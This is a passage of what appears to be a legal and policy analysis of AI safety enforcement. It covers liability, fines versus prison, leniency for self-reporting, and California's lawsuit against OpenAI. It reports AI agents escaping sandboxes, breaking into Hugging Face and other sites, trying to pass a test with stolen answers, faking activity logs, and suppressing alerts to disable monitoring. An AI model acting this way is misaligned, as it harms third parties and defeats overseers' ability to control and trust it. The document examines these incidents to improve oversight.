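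Weil proposes to make developers pay for that remaining risk in near-miss cases. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a clinical trial, where some of them suffer terrible side effects. They sue, and the court awards damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster that a similar system might have caused. Developers would have a reason to look for new safety measures, since following a list of approved precautions would not protect them.

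Weil's scheme of punitive damages for near misses depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, he doubts that the damages would persuade developers to reduce the most extreme risks. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and Weil admits that the methods for this still need work. The scheme also requires someone to sue, and Hugging Face chose not to.

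Compulsory insurance could also help. Weil wanted SB 1047 to require more coverage for more hazardous systems, partly because a reckless developer would have to convince a more cautious insurer to cover it. The premium would make the company pay for some of the risk in advance. But Shavell warns that insurance can make people less careful if the insurer cannot observe what they do. A utility with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy might stop training its operators properly if its insurer wouldn't notice. An AI insurer could probably verify that a company had run a test but would struggle to tell whether managers took the results seriously.

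A government could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that such a rule ignores how likely an accident is. A chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage could have expected losses of only $100,000, which its owner might be able to pay comfortably without having millions in the bank. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both asset requirements and compulsory insurance may exclude parties with few assets from activities they ought to be able to undertake. In AI, this would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors.

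### What prison adds

A fine can fail to deter because the company pays it, while managers decide whether to break the law. Suppose an executive owns $20 million of the company's shares and will receive a $1 million bonus if a model launches on time. A $1.2 billion fine would reduce the value of those shares by 2.4 per cent, or $480,000. If the overall chance of being fined is 6 per cent, the executive's expected loss is about $29,000. Skipping the safety step to launch on time would therefore leave the executive far better off on average, even though it would save the company only $50 million against an expected fine of $72 million.

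The government could fine the executive instead, but the company might reimburse the fine, and an executive has limited assets. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, emphasises the problem of limited assets. If the fine needed to deter someone exceeds what they own, only a nonmonetary sanction will work.

Prison avoids both difficulties. A company can pay an executive's legal fees and promise the executive a job afterwards, but it cannot serve the sentence. Becker also observed that people who could earn more outside prison generally lose more from imprisonment. If the executive would give up $20 million to avoid each year in prison, a two-year sentence is equivalent to a $40 million fine. Even if the higher standard of proof halves the overall chance of punishment to 3 per cent, the expected sanction is $1.2 million, which is more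 than the bonus.

Prison is an expensive way to deter people. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so apart from the cost of collecting it, society loses little. A prison sentence harms the offender, and taxpayers pay for the guards and the buildings. Shavell therefore argues that governments should rely on fines first. As long as an offender can afford a larger fine, replacing part of the prison sentence with a larger fine will deter the same people at a lower cost.

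*The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1987) shows that courts with perfect information would never have to impose nonmonetary sanctions such as prison, because the threat would deter everyone who could be deterred. Real courts have imperfect information, so they do have to impose them. A jury judging an executive's decision about a new and poorly understood model could easily make a mistake, so the harms of using prison also include imprisoning some people who acted reasonably.

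### Whether civil penalties could do the same job

These arguments support prosecuting managers much more than prosecuting companies. Convicting a company mostly leads to a fine, and a civil court could impose the same fine on less proof. If the government would win half of its civil cases but only a quarter of its criminal ones, the criminal fine would have to be twice as large to deter as much. Criminal trials would probably also cost more.

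A conviction also brings the stigma that Slabe values, but unlike a fine, stigma raises no money for the public, and employees who had nothing to do with the violation may lose their jobs. If the aim is only to deter, a larger civil penalty looks less wasteful and would be simpler. But legislators may not agree to one, as the cuts in California and New York suggest. In that case, a conviction might still deter a company that would willingly pay $1 million, because stigma has no statutory maximum.

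A legislature could also make executives personally liable for civil fines and forbid their companies to reimburse or insure them. Shavell's model supports the idea, since banning insurance generally makes people take more care when insurers cannot monitor their behaviour. The Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken deterrence. A company could get round a ban on reimbursement by raising its executives' salaries in advance, though it would then have to put a price on the risk. Personal fines are also limited by what the executive owns.

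Another civil tool is the clawback, which makes executives return pay they have already earned. Clawing back only the $1 million bonus would deter little, because with a 6 per cent overall chance of losing it, the executive's expected loss is just $60,000. The law would have to put much more at stake. If it required the company to withhold $20 million of the executive's pay for several years, and the executive to forfeit all of it for a serious violation, the expected loss would be $1.2 million, the same as from the threat of two years in prison in the earlier example. Civil sanctions may therefore replace much of the deterrent effect of prison for very well-paid executives, but they would work less well on an employee with modest savings who falsifies a test result.

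Any of these sanctions can be too severe. Suppose the safety step costs $50 million but prevents only $20 million of expected harm. Skipping it would be better, but a company facing an expected sanction of $72 million will take it anyway and waste $30 million. A legislature that requires a specific step has presumably decided that it is worth the cost, so the greater danger comes from vague duties. A company that can't tell what the law requires may pay for useless precautions or cancel valuable research. The threat of prison makes this worse, because a manager bears the whole risk of a sentence but receives only a small part of the benefit of, for example, a new model that speeds up the search for medicines.

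Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, thinks that people overstate such concerns. He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters hope, companies will still have strong incentives to invest in it after paying for the harm it causes. This argument is persuasive for damages that match the harm, but less so for a prison sentence or a fine based on turnover. Neither has to bear any relation to the harm, so either could stop work that does more good than damage.

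### Races and short horizons

So far the company has gained only the $50 million it saved. But suppose the safety step would delay a launch by a month, and the company thinks a month's lead over its rivals is worth $2 billion. Skipping the step is now worth $2.05 billion. If the overall chance of being fined is 6 per cent, deterring the company would take a fine of about $34 billion, more than two-thirds of its value. The European maximum of $1.2 billion would not deter it even if the fine were certain. Weil mentions winner-take-all races only briefly, as something that may distort the market, but on these figures a race could make every fine in current law too small to deter.

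Enforcing the rules against all competitors would deter some companies from skipping safety steps. A developer that skips them only because it fears falling behind less careful rivals has no reason to if it expects those rivals to comply. But a developer that wants to pull ahead has as much to gain as before, because it would be the only one to save the month by skipping safety steps. Neither will be reassured if its main rival is abroad. Weil says courts may struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer with few assets in their country.

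Delay also weakens deterrence. If a company discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a $1.2 billion fine payable in five years is worth about $745 million today. With a 6 per cent overall chance of being fined, the expected sanction drops from $72 million to about $45 million, and the $50 million shortcut becomes profitable again.

Managers who expect AI to transform the world soon may discount the fine much more heavily. They may believe that before any trial ends, either their company will be so successful that the fine is trivial or a catastrophe will have left no court to impose it. If they put the chance of either outcome at 50 per cent, the original expected sanction of $72 million falls to $36 million. A prison sentence has the same weakness because it also comes only after a trial, and the prospect of a pardon could reduce its deterrent effect further.

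Against such managers, a modest sanction that starts immediately could work better than a severe one in five years. The $1,000 daily penalty in New York and Illinois would take about 137 years to reach $50 million, while a penalty of $1 million a day would take 50 days. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, takes away the gain itself. If a judge quickly blocked the launch until the company completed the safety step, the company would lose the month's lead that made skipping the step worthwhile. But an injunction works this way only if someone discovers the violation before the launch.

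## How violations come to light, and leniency for those who report them

A developer can skip a safety test without anyone outside the company noticing, because the model, the test and the records are all on its own systems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this opacity makes it hard to verify a company's safety claims and to establish liability when something goes wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which officials can then check. But at a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

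### How outsiders find out

Compulsory incident reports are the most direct source of information, but they can contain very little detail. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. California's SB 53 also exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders who know about an incident from checking whether the company described it fully.

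Audits can go deeper if the auditors can choose what to examine. METR and Redwood, which investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had fixed the problem. Mission Local says their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the week Fortune reported but still leaves out May, when OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet.

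Employees are often the only people who can see that a colleague has skipped a test or rewritten a result. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report serious risks, but it doesn't pay them. An employee who owns shares in the company could lose a lot of money by exposing a scandal. National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* describes a three-year pilot programme, started in August 2024, in which the U.S. Justice Department offers rewards for tips about certain corporate crimes. AI safety is not among the enforcement priorities the article lists.

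Victims may notice an attack before the developer does. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, although Hugging Face didn't know whose agent was responsible. Journalists also find some incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. However, if a developer skips a test and no harm results, there is no victim to notice, and a journalist is unlikely to hear of it unless an employee talks.

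OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all voluntarily disclosed further incidents after July. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI may see its own case this way. It published a technical report in August, and California sued it in November. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. However, Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so staying quiet would probably not have prevented the lawsuit.

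### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

In July, soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena explained why the state laws arguably did not require a report. The attack could qualify only under the definition concerning deceptive models, and it would have to meet every part of that definition.

They thought the attack might count as deception, since the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence at the time showed that they had hidden what they did. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply. The hardest part was showing a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because most improvements in a model, including better hacking ability, make a disaster more likely in some sense.

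California's officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding greatly strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

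Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper flaw. A company may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report. It could therefore honestly conclude that it had nothing to report, and a company that wanted to hide an incident would have a plausible excuse for saying nothing.

OpenAI reported the attack to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to report "serious incidents", which it defines as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. It is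 also uncertain whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the attack.

OpenAI did not report a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Its agents had flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company may have thought the incident fell outside the rule. If so, the rule's vagueness let the company decide which of two attacks to report to the regulator.

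Legislators could reduce this discretion by listing events that a company can observe. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. Three of the four triggers in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act also require no harm, and the bill sets a 72-hour deadline, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

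### Why a company may prefer not to look

Even with a perfect definition, companies can only report what they notice. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), showed that liability can discourage a company from looking for violations. A company that monitors its employees will usually prevent some violations, which reduces what it owes. But monitoring also produces evidence of the violations that still happen, so the government is more likely to learn about them. If this evidence adds more to the company's liability than prevention removes, a company liable for every violation saves money by monitoring less.

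Suppose a developer's agents escape from their test environment four times a year. Each escape carries a fine of $100 million, and the government learns of 20 per cent of them, so the company expects to pay $80 million a year. Better monitoring would cost $10 million a year and halve the number of escapes, but the alerts and logs would raise the government's chance of learning about each one to 60 per cent. Expected fines would rise to $120 million a year, so the company is better off not monitoring. Doubling the fine makes this worse, because monitoring would then add $80 million to expected fines instead of $40 million.

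Arlen and Kraakman favoured combining a high standard penalty with a much lower one for companies that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate. If the fine for a self-reported escape were $25 million, the developer would pay $50 million in fines and $10 million for monitoring. This $60 million total is less than the $80 million it expects to pay if it does not monitor itself.

A discount of 75 per cent is not always enough, though. Suppose the company learns of an escape that the government has only a 20 per cent chance of discovering. It expects to lose $20 million by hiding the escape and $25 million by reporting it, so it will stay silent. To change that, the government could raise the fine for a concealed escape above $125 million or cut the fine for a reported one below $20 million.

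SB 53 creates a similar incentive. Large developers must summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from internal use, but the law does not say how thorough the assessments must be. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. Kierans and colleagues cite research that a similar problem preceded the Fukushima disaster of 2011, with Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraging "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

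Developers have other reasons to monitor their agents, since an escaped agent could damage their own systems. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A legal duty to monitor would also stop a careful company from losing ground to rivals that save money by not monitoring.

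### What the threat of prosecution adds

Criminal liability may give managers more reason to avoid learning about dangers. If an offence requires knowledge of a danger, a manager who never sees the alerts has a defence. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that it was deliberate. A negligence offence would give managers more reason to look, because failing to look could be part of the offence.

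The risk of prosecution also affects who has to answer questions. Under the Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, people can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, even in a civil case, but not if the only danger is a civil penalty. Making a safety breach a crime could therefore allow engineers to stay silent about an incident they would otherwise have to explain. Prosecutors can compel the testimony by granting immunity, but then they can't use it against the engineer. Criminalizing breaches may make less difference than it seems, since an engineer whose AI agents broke into another company's systems might already fear prosecution under computer-crime laws.

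Corporations have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president of two companies had to hand over their records even if the contents incriminated him personally, although the government could not tell a jury that he had produced them. An AI company therefore couldn't use the Fifth Amendment to avoid filing an incident report or to withhold its logs. If employees invoked the right for themselves, however, investigators would lose some of the explanations they need to interpret those logs.

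Lawyers can make these explanations harder to get. The Court ruled in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that conversations between a company's lawyers and its employees can be confidential if their purpose is legal advice. The underlying facts are not confidential, but an investigator may have to find them without the interview notes. A company that fears prosecution has good reason to put lawyers in charge of its internal review, and employees may hire their own lawyers and say less. This could also slow down engineers trying to prevent another escape.

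Companies can also withhold information in civil cases. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered civil subpoenas largely with public material and redacted documents. The risk of prosecution probably makes this problem worse mainly by frightening individuals, so a leniency scheme that protects only the company would not cover many of the people who know what happened.

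### The Justice Department's policy for companies

On 10 March 2026, the U.S. Justice Department issued its first department-wide self-disclosure policy. A company qualifies if it promptly reports misconduct that the department did not know about, before there is an imminent threat of discovery, and if it had no earlier obligation to report it to the department. It must then cooperate fully and correct the problem. National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026) adds that a company can still qualify after a whistleblower has gone to the department, if it reports within 120 days of the whistleblower's internal report.

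In return, the department agrees not to prosecute, which lawyers call a declination. The company may still have to give up its profits. Balt, a medical device manufacturer that disclosed the bribery of a physician at a French hospital, received the first declination under the policy a week after it began and gave up its gains from the scheme. The previous policy offered only a presumption of declination. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says the new one effectively mandates a declination unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm, widespread misconduct or a previous offence.

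A company that cooperates but falls short of these conditions can still avoid a trial. The department will usually offer it an agreement lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the low end of the sentencing guidelines.

The policy does not cover individuals or cartels. Telling another agency generally doesn't count as disclosure under the policy, according to Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*, so a company that reported an incident to California would normally have to report separately to the department. The department also cannot make promises on behalf of state attorneys general, so a declination would not have ended Arizona's criminal investigation or California's civil suit.

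OpenAI might have struggled to qualify anyway, because it told law enforcement about the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. A prosecutor could argue that discovery was already imminent, while OpenAI could reply that nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible.

There is little evidence so far on what the policy achieves. Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reports that an optometry practice in New Jersey later became the first healthcare company to obtain a declination under the policy. Such cases suggest that the department keeps its promise, but they don't show whether the companies would have stayed silent without it.

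### Leniency for cartels

Cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices, are also hard for governments to detect. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division therefore offers full leniency to only the first member of each cartel to report. That company must report promptly after discovering the conduct, stop taking part, cooperate and try to compensate the victims. It must not have coerced the other members or clearly led the cartel.

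The successful applicant avoids criminal charges. If it comes forward before an investigation begins, its directors, officers and employees avoid them too, provided they admit their part and cooperate. Victims can still sue, but if the company helps them, it owes only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. A company that reports second may get a lower fine for cooperating but is not promised immunity.

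The scheme works by making cartel members distrust one another. The department strengthened it in 1993, and Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that cartel discoveries jumped soon afterwards and then fell below their earlier level. One would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. But Miller could observe only the cartels that the government discovered, so his evidence about deterrence is indirect.

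The method would be harder to apply to AI safety, because a company that skips a test usually has no partner in another company who could report it. The closest equivalent would be immunity for the first employee to come forward with evidence. Managers who agreed to conceal an escape would then each have to worry that another would report it first.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation uses leniency to learn about hazards rather than to catch offenders. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the information. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, tried to collect such reports itself in 1975, but aviation workers were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the following year.

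A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. If the regulator learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will not impose the penalty. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. It also does not cover anyone the regulator has found to have committed another violation in the previous five years.

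NASA has received more than two million reports, so the promise clearly persuades people to write. It is much less clear how many accidents it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period, and a rise in reports might mean either more hazards or more willingness to describe them.

An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could work well for near misses, such as an agent that finds a way out of its test environment but doesn't use it. It would be less useful for punishing a company that ignored the problem. The aviation regulator generally can't use the confidential reports in enforcement, and under a similar rule for AI, prosecutors would have to find their evidence elsewhere.

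### What a leniency rule for AI incidents would need

All these schemes offer leniency in advance in exchange for information. An executive grants a pardon at its discretion, usually after the government has discovered the offence, and the recipient need not reveal anything to get it. A pardon therefore does nothing to uncover hidden violations, and someone who expects one has less reason to confess in return for leniency. A pardon can still help investigators, because a person who no longer risks prosecution can no longer refuse to testify about others.

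A leniency rule for AI would have to start with a duty to monitor. Otherwise a company could avoid both the fine and the trouble of reporting by never looking for incidents. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, along with the power to investigate and a duty to preserve evidence for five years. A company that failed to monitor would then be in breach even if nobody could prove that its agents had escaped.

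The rule would also need to penalise developers that hide incidents much more heavily than those that report them. At present, a developer that conceals a reportable incident in California faces a penalty of at most $1 million for that violation. If it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and penalised, its expected penalty is at most $200,000. Reporting the incident does not guarantee a reduction in any other penalty and may lead to a lawsuit. A better rule would sharply reduce the penalty for the safety failure that the report reveals and keep a severe penalty for concealment.

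Copying the Justice Department's policy would not achieve this, because if AI companies had to report incidents to the department, they would not qualify for leniency for doing so. The rule would have to reward companies for complete and timely reports even though the law already requires them. Arnold and Llerena suggest accepting a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident, so that its engineers don't have to write the full report while they are still containing the agents.

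The promise of leniency must also bind everyone who could punish the company. California could bind its own officials by statute, but only Congress could make a single promise covering both state and federal enforcement. Junior employees would need protection too, perhaps on the aviation model, but managers who knowingly hid an incident should get none.

The Justice Department treats severe harm as a reason to withhold a declination, which makes sense as punishment. But the government needs information most urgently from a developer that has just lost control of a dangerous model, so even then the developer should get a reduced penalty if it reports at once. It should still have to compensate victims and give up any gains from the violation. The reduction should shrink each time the same failure recurs. Otherwise, a company could keep reporting model escapes without fixing the sandbox.

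## Who investigates, who brings the case and what a court can order

Four kinds of enforcer might pursue a serious breach of an AI safety duty: a state attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the main U.S. consumer-protection agency), the U.S. Justice Department, or the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. They differ in how easily they can get evidence and in how much they can do without a court.

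| Enforcer | How it gets evidence | What it can do | Frontier AI record |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Civil subpoenas; grand juries and search warrants where they have criminal powers | Sue for penalties and court orders; in some states, prosecute | Lawsuits by California and Florida; criminal investigations in Florida and Arizona |
| Federal Trade Commission | Civil demands for documents and answers | Order a company to stop a practice; ask a court for penalties | An industry-wide investigation |
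| U.S. Justice Department | Grand juries and search warrants | Prosecute, or settle in return for reforms | No announced charges over the Hugging Face attack |
| European Commission's AI Office | Requests for documents; access to models | Fines, and restrictions on a model, through the Commission | Powers in force only since August 2026 |

State attorneys general have been the most active enforcers. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California joined them, according to the Associated Press. Those cases concern the safety of people who use ChatGPT, particularly the young, but 15 states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The states' main weakness is probably a shortage of technical staff. California's complaint lists eight lawyers below Attorney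 General Bonta, and much of the evidence will be the logs of AI agents, which few lawyers can interpret. The state can hire experts, but many of the best qualified people work for developers.

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its budget in the 2024 fiscal year was about $426 million, which also had to cover merger reviews and scam cases. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but once it obtains an order against the company, it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court took away the agency's usual method of recovering consumers' money. Myrow warns that investigations like the FTC's current one can take years.

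The Justice Department has more than 100,000 employees, including the FBI's agents and a section that specialises in computer crime. Federal law makes hacking a crime, but it is aimed at people who break into computers on purpose, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the AI agents to attack Hugging Face. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force would have less basis for challenging Bonta's suit than a suit under SB 53, because Bonta's suit relies on laws that apply to every business.

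The AI Office can appoint independent experts to test a developer's model through its interface or source code. American enforcers have no such explicit power. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on frontier models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If the Commission tried to fine OpenAI for the company's actions in July, OpenAI could argue that the power to fine was not yet in force.

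### Civil subpoenas, grand juries and search warrants

A company that receives a civil subpoena searches its own records. Its lawyers decide which documents answer the request, redact parts of them and negotiate over the rest. If the company holds back too much, the attorney general must ask a judge to order it to comply, and the company risks contempt of court only if it defies that order. This can work well when the company wants to cooperate, but it works badly when the government is looking for information the company has chosen not to reveal, because the government may not know which documents to ask for.

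In a criminal investigation, prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in secret, orders people to testify or hand over documents, and decides whether there is enough evidence for a charge. Prosecutors can also ask a judge for a search warrant if they can show probable cause to believe a search will find evidence of a crime. Agents can then arrive without notice and copy the company's servers. Surprise could matter a great deal in an AI case because the best evidence of what managers knew may be a log showing who opened an alert and when. Companies routinely overwrite old logs, and a dishonest company might edit them.

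Raiding an AI developer would also be risky because the seized servers might hold the model itself, and a police evidence store is not a safe place for a model that can hack. A warrant limited to alerts, internal messages and records of who approved each test would avoid this risk, but investigators would still need someone to explain what they had seized.

Civil and criminal investigations can run at the same time. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that a company officer had given in a civil case, because the government hadn't brought that case merely to gather evidence for a prosecution. Moving evidence the other way is harder. Federal rules keep grand jury evidence secret, and the Court held in *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983) that even the Justice Department's civil lawyers need a judge's permission to see it. A government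 that relies on a grand jury may therefore learn more than it could through civil subpoenas but be unable to tell the public any of it unless it brings charges. This is a serious drawback when the main problem is that nobody outside the company knows how often AI agents escape.

### Fines without a jury

An agency that can impose fines itself avoids the delay and expense of a trial. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) made it harder for federal agencies to do this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had accused George Jarkesy of misleading investors in two hedge funds, for which he had raised about $24 million. It tried the case before its own administrative judge and fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000.

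The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Jarkesy had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal civil cases of the kind that English common-law courts used to hear. The Court reasoned that the SEC's claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim and that the penalty was meant to punish and deter, not to compensate anyone. A money penalty can therefore be civil under *Hudson*, which leaves the government free to prosecute as well, and still be punitive enough to entitle the defendant to a civil jury.

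*Jarkesy* left in place *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which allowed an agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. Congress had created those safety duties, and the common law had nothing like them. If Congress gave a new agency the power to fine frontier developers, a fine for lying about a safety test would look like the penalty in *Jarkesy*, so the developer could probably insist on a jury. A fine for skipping an audit would look more like the one in *Atlas Roofing*. But the *Jarkesy* majority read that case narrowly, so Congress could not be sure that courts would allow the audit fine without a jury.

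*Jarkesy* has little effect on existing AI laws. The FTC and the state attorneys general already have to go to court to obtain penalties. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so it doesn't prevent New York's financial regulator from imposing its $1,000 daily fine. California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under its Unfair Competition Law. A judge rather than a jury will therefore probably decide Bonta's case against OpenAI.

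### California v. OpenAI

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It sued 47 days later in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add other defendants later.

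California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models could hack and did not behave predictably, but removed their safeguards for experiments and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The state would find that culture hard to prove, but it may not need to. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

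The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The state also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights that a whole community shares.

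The front page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it penalise breaches of other laws as "unlawful" practices. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

There are good reasons to lead with the older laws, though. California officials had already said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, and a case about a company's safety framework can turn into a dispute over what the company meant by its own words. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this and said that its framework's language was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026).

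The penalties depend almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the judge counted 80 escapes, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If a million Californians had paid for ChatGPT after OpenAI misled them about its safety, and the judge counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. There is precedent for a large count. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising. But Johnson & Johnson had made its statements in brochures and other material that the court could count. It may be harder to show how many people saw a promise about OpenAI's sandboxes.

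The nuisance claim is a riskier legal argument. Californian cities and counties used the same theory against companies that had promoted lead paint, and in 2014 a judge ordered three of the companies to pay $1.15 billion to make homes safe. An appeals court later narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the litigation began. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021, warning in effect that nuisance law could displace the law on dangerous products. OpenAI could also object that lead paint was already on people's walls, whereas most of the harm Bonta fears, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, has not happened.

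He answers that the attacks are continuing. The state says that OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and, in a separate incident, gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can still do this, a judge may be more willing to treat the danger as present.

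Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but it is hard to tell while most remain undisclosed.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, saying the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. In its complaint, the state dismisses part of what OpenAI handed over as "self-serving blog posts" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. Big companies often argue over subpoenas for months, so an incomplete answer after less than seven weeks is weak evidence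 of bad faith. The state's accusation would be stronger if OpenAI had refused to provide a simple list of incidents, which should not take long to compile.

OpenAI's spokesperson said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's argument that California has singled it out is not much of a legal defence, since other companies' violations would not excuse its own. It might do better to argue that developers have to test dangerous abilities with reduced safeguards to learn how dangerous their models are, and that punishing accidents during tests will lead to fewer tests. Bonta can reply that he objects to the sandbox and the lack of monitoring, and that OpenAI could have fixed both without giving up the tests.

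Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce court-ordered safeguards and a fuller account of what happened, because the state can demand evidence through discovery. Bonta says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's published timeline, its own monitoring raised an alert. Internal records should show how much each contributed to detecting it. Myrow notes that the public might never find out if the parties settle before trial. No court had ruled on any of the claims by 17 November, the day after Bonta filed the suit.

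### Florida's two tracks

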